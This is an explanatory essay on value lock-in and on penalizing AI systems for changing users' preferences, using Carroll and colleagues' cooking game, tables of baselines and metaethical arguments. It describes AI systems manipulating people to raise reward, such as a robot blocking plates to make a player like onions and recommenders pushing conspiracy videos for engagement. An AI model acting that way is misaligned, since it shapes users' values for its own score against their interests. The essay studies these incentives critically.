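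Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a more exact definition, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) prefers to the alternatives. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but will very probably hold values from a much smaller set afterwards. Lock-in is therefore a drop in uncertainty about which values will prevail. The values don't have to stay fixed. A society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust would also count as locked in.

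In 2024, Carroll and colleagues adapted the term to "reward lock-in", meaning that an AI system "unnaturally" keeps one person at a particular set of preferences during their interaction. They describe this as "more localized and near-term" than value lock-in. The two might overlap if the interaction lasted a long time and the system were widespread in society, but Carroll and colleagues leave that possibility outside the scope of their paper.

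In full value lock-in, values stay fixed for a very long time, across a whole society, and in a way that is hard to reverse. Reward lock-in requires only that values stay fixed. Whether a penalty on induced change is a mild value lock-in depends on how many of the other three conditions also hold.

### A robot that guards the onions

Scoring a system by people's initial preferences gives the clearest case of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a cooking game in which a human player and a robot make soup together. Each soup earns 25 points. Someone has to put three onions in the pot, and someone has to fetch a plate and deliver the soup.

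The player also has a preference between the two jobs, written θ, which runs from 0 to 1. Each onion the player places is worth an extra θ points to them, and each soup they deliver is worth an extra 1 − θ. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so placing an onion moves θ halfway to 1 and delivering a soup moves it halfway to 0. Similarly, research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* finds that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

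Suppose the player starts at θ = 0 and cares only about deliveries. One onion would raise θ to 0.5, and three would raise it to 0.875. If the robot always does the other job, each soup is worth:

| The player's job | By the starting taste (θ = 0) | By an onion lover's taste (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering soup | 26 | 25 |
| Placing onions | 25 | 28 |

A robot trained on real-time reward earns 28 instead of 26 if it turns the player into an onion lover. It can do this by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions.

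A robot scored by the player's initial preferences has the opposite incentive. Carroll and colleagues imagine the player wandering into a far corner of the kitchen, finding only onions, and deciding to carry one back because it is little trouble and would help the team. The robot gets in the way because, if the player came to prefer placing onions, each soup would lose a point under the initial preferences, even though the player would be enjoying the game more.

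The robot will give up only so much to prevent this. Judged by the player's starting taste, keeping the player on deliveries saves 20 points over 20 soups. One more soup is worth 25 points, so the robot would allow the change if the new division of work let the pair finish 21. This kind of lock-in is therefore worst when a change brings little that the person already valued, as when someone discovers a new interest.

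A penalty for departing from initial preferences is a weaker version of this score. With penalty weight *a*, each soup is worth 28 − 3*a* once the player loves onions, compared with 26 if the player never changes. The two are equal when *a* is 2/3, so that is the only weight that gives the robot no reason to interfere. Over a long game, the robot gains by pushing the player towards onions if the weight is lower, and by keeping the player away from them if it is higher.

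### Measuring preferences again

Designers could periodically remeasure the player's taste and update the baseline. But if the robot has blocked every onion, θ is still 0 and the baseline doesn't change. If the player has placed one onion, θ is 0.5. By that taste, placing onions is worth 26.5 points per soup and delivering is worth 25.5, so the robot now has a reason to guard the plates instead.

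Carroll and colleagues also consider a system that makes a new plan at every step, using the person's preferences at that moment. This fixes some of the earlier problem cases. The assistant encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops once he is an unhappy poet, and the recommender stops showing clickbait once the user is disillusioned. But the system still shows Bob conspiracy content if he is already a conspiracy theorist, because he approves of what he has become.

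How a platform asks about preferences can also affect the answers. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when researchers described it by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. A platform that chooses how to ask therefore has some influence over its own baseline.

### Holding people to the path they were on

The natural baseline avoids the problem in the kitchen. If the robot had stood still, the player would have carried the onion back and begun to like onions, so the robot has nothing to gain by getting in the player's way.

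Carroll and colleagues say that designers who use this baseline give up the chance for AI to help people improve beyond their natural path. Suppose a man's prejudice against his neighbours is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and would fade steadily to 4 over twenty years as he got to know them. An assistant that answers his questions honestly gets him to 4 in one year. If designers add up the yearly gaps from the natural path, the assistant is penalized 38 points for helping him early. If it helped him get to 0, it would be penalized for as long as it ran.

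This is a real drawback, but it isn't lock-in by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition. A system under constrained real-time reward can't move people off their natural paths, so it leaves the uncertainty about their future values unchanged and adds no lock-in to whatever society already had. A penalty measured from the same baseline only approximates this.

The defence depends on the baseline being up to date. Suppose a platform forecasts in 2028 how its users' views on farming animals will develop. In 2030 a new moral movement appears and persuades a tenth of the people who hear about it. The forecast didn't include the movement, so the platform counts the movement's converts as people the recommender changed. The recommender can reduce its penalty by showing fewer posts about the movement. The penalty therefore pushes users' views towards the 2028 forecast, even though nobody intended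 to suppress the movement.

A comparison group would fix much of this, because its members would hear about the movement from other sources.

### The other baselines

The remaining baselines hold different things in place.

| Baseline | What it holds in place | For how long | How hard to reverse | Effect across many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Each person's starting preferences | While the person uses the system | Harder over time, if people come to endorse staying as they are | Existing disagreements persist |
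| Natural path, kept up to date | Nothing that wouldn't have lasted anyway | No added time | Easy | Society changes much as it would have |
| Natural path, from a stored forecast | The path designers expected | Until they update the forecast | Fairly easy, once someone notices | New movements spread more slowly |
| Stepwise inaction | Nothing, since it accepts each change once made | One step | Easy | Small changes can add up |
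| Existing system | The current version's influence | Until the next release | Hard without data from before the system | Everyone keeps that influence |
| Human counterpart | A profession's customs | Until designers revise the standard | Fairly easy | Many people may shift the same way |
| Fully informed person | A destination that designers have estimated | While they trust the estimate | Hard, if they dismiss objections as uninformed | May draw everyone towards one set of values |

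Using initial preferences as the baseline fixes values most firmly, but it doesn't produce the single dominant ideology that people usually associate with value lock-in. People keep the values they started with, so a divided society stays divided. In passages quoted in the review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill wants institutions that preserve "a plurality of values and the possibility of desirable moral progress." This baseline would protect that plurality but impede moral progress. The fully informed baseline is closer to the usual idea of lock-in, because designers could use it to justify moving everyone in the same direction.

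None of the baselines is irreversible by itself, because a platform can remove a penalty the next time it trains its recommender. *Value lock-in*, a short reference entry, makes irreversibility the core of its definition, under which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Forethought describes how a government might achieve that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work. The government would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, store copies in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

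### The argument that the penalty is a lock-in

Someone who thinks that the penalty is a mild form of value lock-in could argue as follows:

1. The penalty makes it costly for an AI system to move people away from a baseline.
2. The baseline comes from the present, because it is either people's current preferences or the path they are already on.
3. AI systems carry a large share of the ideas that might change people's minds.
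4. So the penalty slows or prevents departures from present values across society.
5. Slowing or preventing such departures for a long time is a mild value lock-in.

A defender of the penalty can accept the first premise and reply that a system will still change people if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. This is true, but it is reassuring only if the reward measures the value of the change to the person. Suppose the penalty for changing a user is 100 points and the system is rewarded for engagement. It would still show conspiracy videos that earn an extra 150 points, but not a history series that earns 20, however much good the series would do.

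The second premise is too broad. A fully informed baseline needn't resemble anyone's present values, and designers can update the other baselines, though an update may change little, as in the cooking game. Forethought describes a political version of this problem, "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. A baseline updated every year could likewise stay the same for decades if each year's preferences led people to endorse the same ones for the next year. Unlike the government, the platform wouldn't necessarily gain power over the people who could stop it.

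The most natural reply is to the third premise, since people also change through friends, work, books and age. A society's values could also change even if no individual's did. *Constructive Alignment* cites research by Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early experiences shape people's core values and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Initial preferences are measured separately for each person, so a new generation would bring a new baseline.

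This reply weakens as AI systems reach more people and supply more of what they read. Suppose someone would otherwise come across 100 ideas a year that might change their mind, and a penalized system withholds half of the ones it handles. The person still sees 95 if the system handles 10 of them, but only 55 if it handles 90. Friends and teachers who use the same system will also have fewer new ideas to pass on, and children may form their starting preferences with AI tutors under the same penalty. Under these conditions, a penalty applied to a billion people is no longer local, even if its effect on each of them is small.

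But a billion users could be under several different rules. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, criticizes MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that keep values diverse. Writing let ideas last for thousands of years, but it also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. If rival AI systems used different baselines, people could still use one system to find ideas that another withheld. A law that imposed the same baseline on every company would remove that safeguard.

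*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* raises a similar worry about regulation in general. It argues that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself stop values from changing, and suggests that many supporters of such limits may want to preserve today's values. MacAskill recognizes part of this problem and calls it the "lock-in paradox": society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. A law against excessive AI influence might be one of those institutions, but people would need to be able to change it.

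The step from the fourth claim to the fifth also leaves out what would happen without the penalty. In the 2022 simulation, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender moved users with varied tastes into one small region. If real systems did the same, people would converge on whichever values best held their attention, and fewer values would survive. A penalty that prevented this would reduce lock-in overall. Stability can also be good. *AGI and lock in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, warns that stable institutions with poorly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, but adds that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive in the long run.

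The argument is therefore strongest against a high penalty for departing from users' initial preferences that applies to every major AI system. It is weak against a natural baseline that designers keep up to date with comparison groups. Its strength against a stored forecast is somewhere between the two. Of the three, the stored forecast is probably the most likely to cause unnoticed problems, because its description resembles that of the natural baseline.

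### If some values are correct

How bad it would be to stay near present values depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. Moral realists believe some values are correct regardless of what anyone thinks of them. They can ask whether people's values would naturally move towards the correct ones or away from them.

In the earlier example, a person starts at 5, would drift to 4 without the system and reaches 8 with it. Suppose the scale measures concern for animals. If the correct level is 9, the system leaves the person 1 point away from it instead of 5. If the correct level is 2, the system leaves them 6 points away instead of 2. The penalty is the same in both cases because it measures distance from the natural path, not from the correct level.

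A realist would therefore want evidence that people's values tend to improve without AI influence. MacAskill names reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion based on them as the most important ways of improving moral views. If these drive natural change, a realist has some reason to favor it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in changing values so far. If values have changed mainly through growth, conquest and fashion, a realist has little reason to expect natural change to lead to the truth. The answer may also differ between countries, since a natural baseline protects the views people would form under censorship as much as those they would form in open debate.

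MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps of many centuries, in which people work out what a flourishing society would be before they do anything irreversible. A penalty could help by keeping AI systems from settling the debate early. But it could also discourage them from offering a good argument that nobody else had thought of.

### If there is no independent standard

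Anti-realists, in the sense relevant here, deny that any values are correct independently of people's attitudes. They can't defend a baseline by saying it leads towards the truth, so they have to base it on the attitudes of the person concerned.

The simplest choice is the person's present attitudes, but these can be mistaken even by the person's own standards. A man who wants to help sick children may admire a charity because he doesn't know it is a fraud. Many anti-realists therefore appeal to an idealized version of the person, who is better informed, calmer or more consistent. This works well in the charity case, since more information shows the man how to get what he already wants. It is less helpful when he has to choose between two things he wants for their own sake, such as loyalty to his family and fairness to strangers, because he could know every fact and still have to decide which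 matters more.

Different ways of idealizing the same person can also lead to different values. Suppose Mina is undecided about eating meat. If she visited a slaughterhouse and then lived with a family of herders, she would become a vegetarian. If she did the same things in the opposite order, she would eat meat with a clear conscience. She would have the same information either way, so "what Mina would want if fully informed" gives two baselines. An AI system that moved her towards one would move her away from the other.

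Designers could let Mina choose how she should be idealized, but her present views about how to reflect may be as mistaken as her views about meat. Asking the idealized Mina instead is circular, because designers would already need to know how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either, since manipulation can also produce approval.

Several reasonable procedures may still give the same answer on many questions. If nearly every careful way of informing Bob leads him to reject the conspiracy theories, designers have some basis for penalizing a system that makes him believe them, even if the same procedures give different answers about meat. But Carroll and colleagues argue that to find these answers, designers would have to either correct for all the biases in people's feedback, which is impossible in general without assumptions about what those biases are, or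 put people in an ideal state of mind that nobody can reach.

These difficulties give anti-realists a reason to stay close to present or natural values. If no outside standard makes Bob's new values better than his old ones, a company can't excuse changing his values by saying it has improved him. His present values are at least his, and nobody chose his natural path in order to increase the company's revenue. He may also want to protect what he cares about now. Forethought notes that failing to lock in one's values can seem "morally reckless" to someone who fears that a fascist regime might take over.

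But fascists could use the same reasoning to protect their regime from liberal democracy, as Forethought also points out. If everyone may entrench their values simply because they hold them, the values that last will be those of the most powerful. Present values also depend a lot on chance. Bob's came from his parents, his school and years of advertising, and an anti-realist who doesn't privilege one idealized version of Bob shouldn't privilege the version who happens to exist when his preferences are measured.

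Many people's present values also include a wish to keep learning. If someone hopes to hear arguments that would change her mind, a system that avoids changing it gives her less of what she wants. An anti-realist who takes her present attitudes seriously would let her ask for those arguments and would not penalize the system for the resulting changes, even if they took her far from her natural path.
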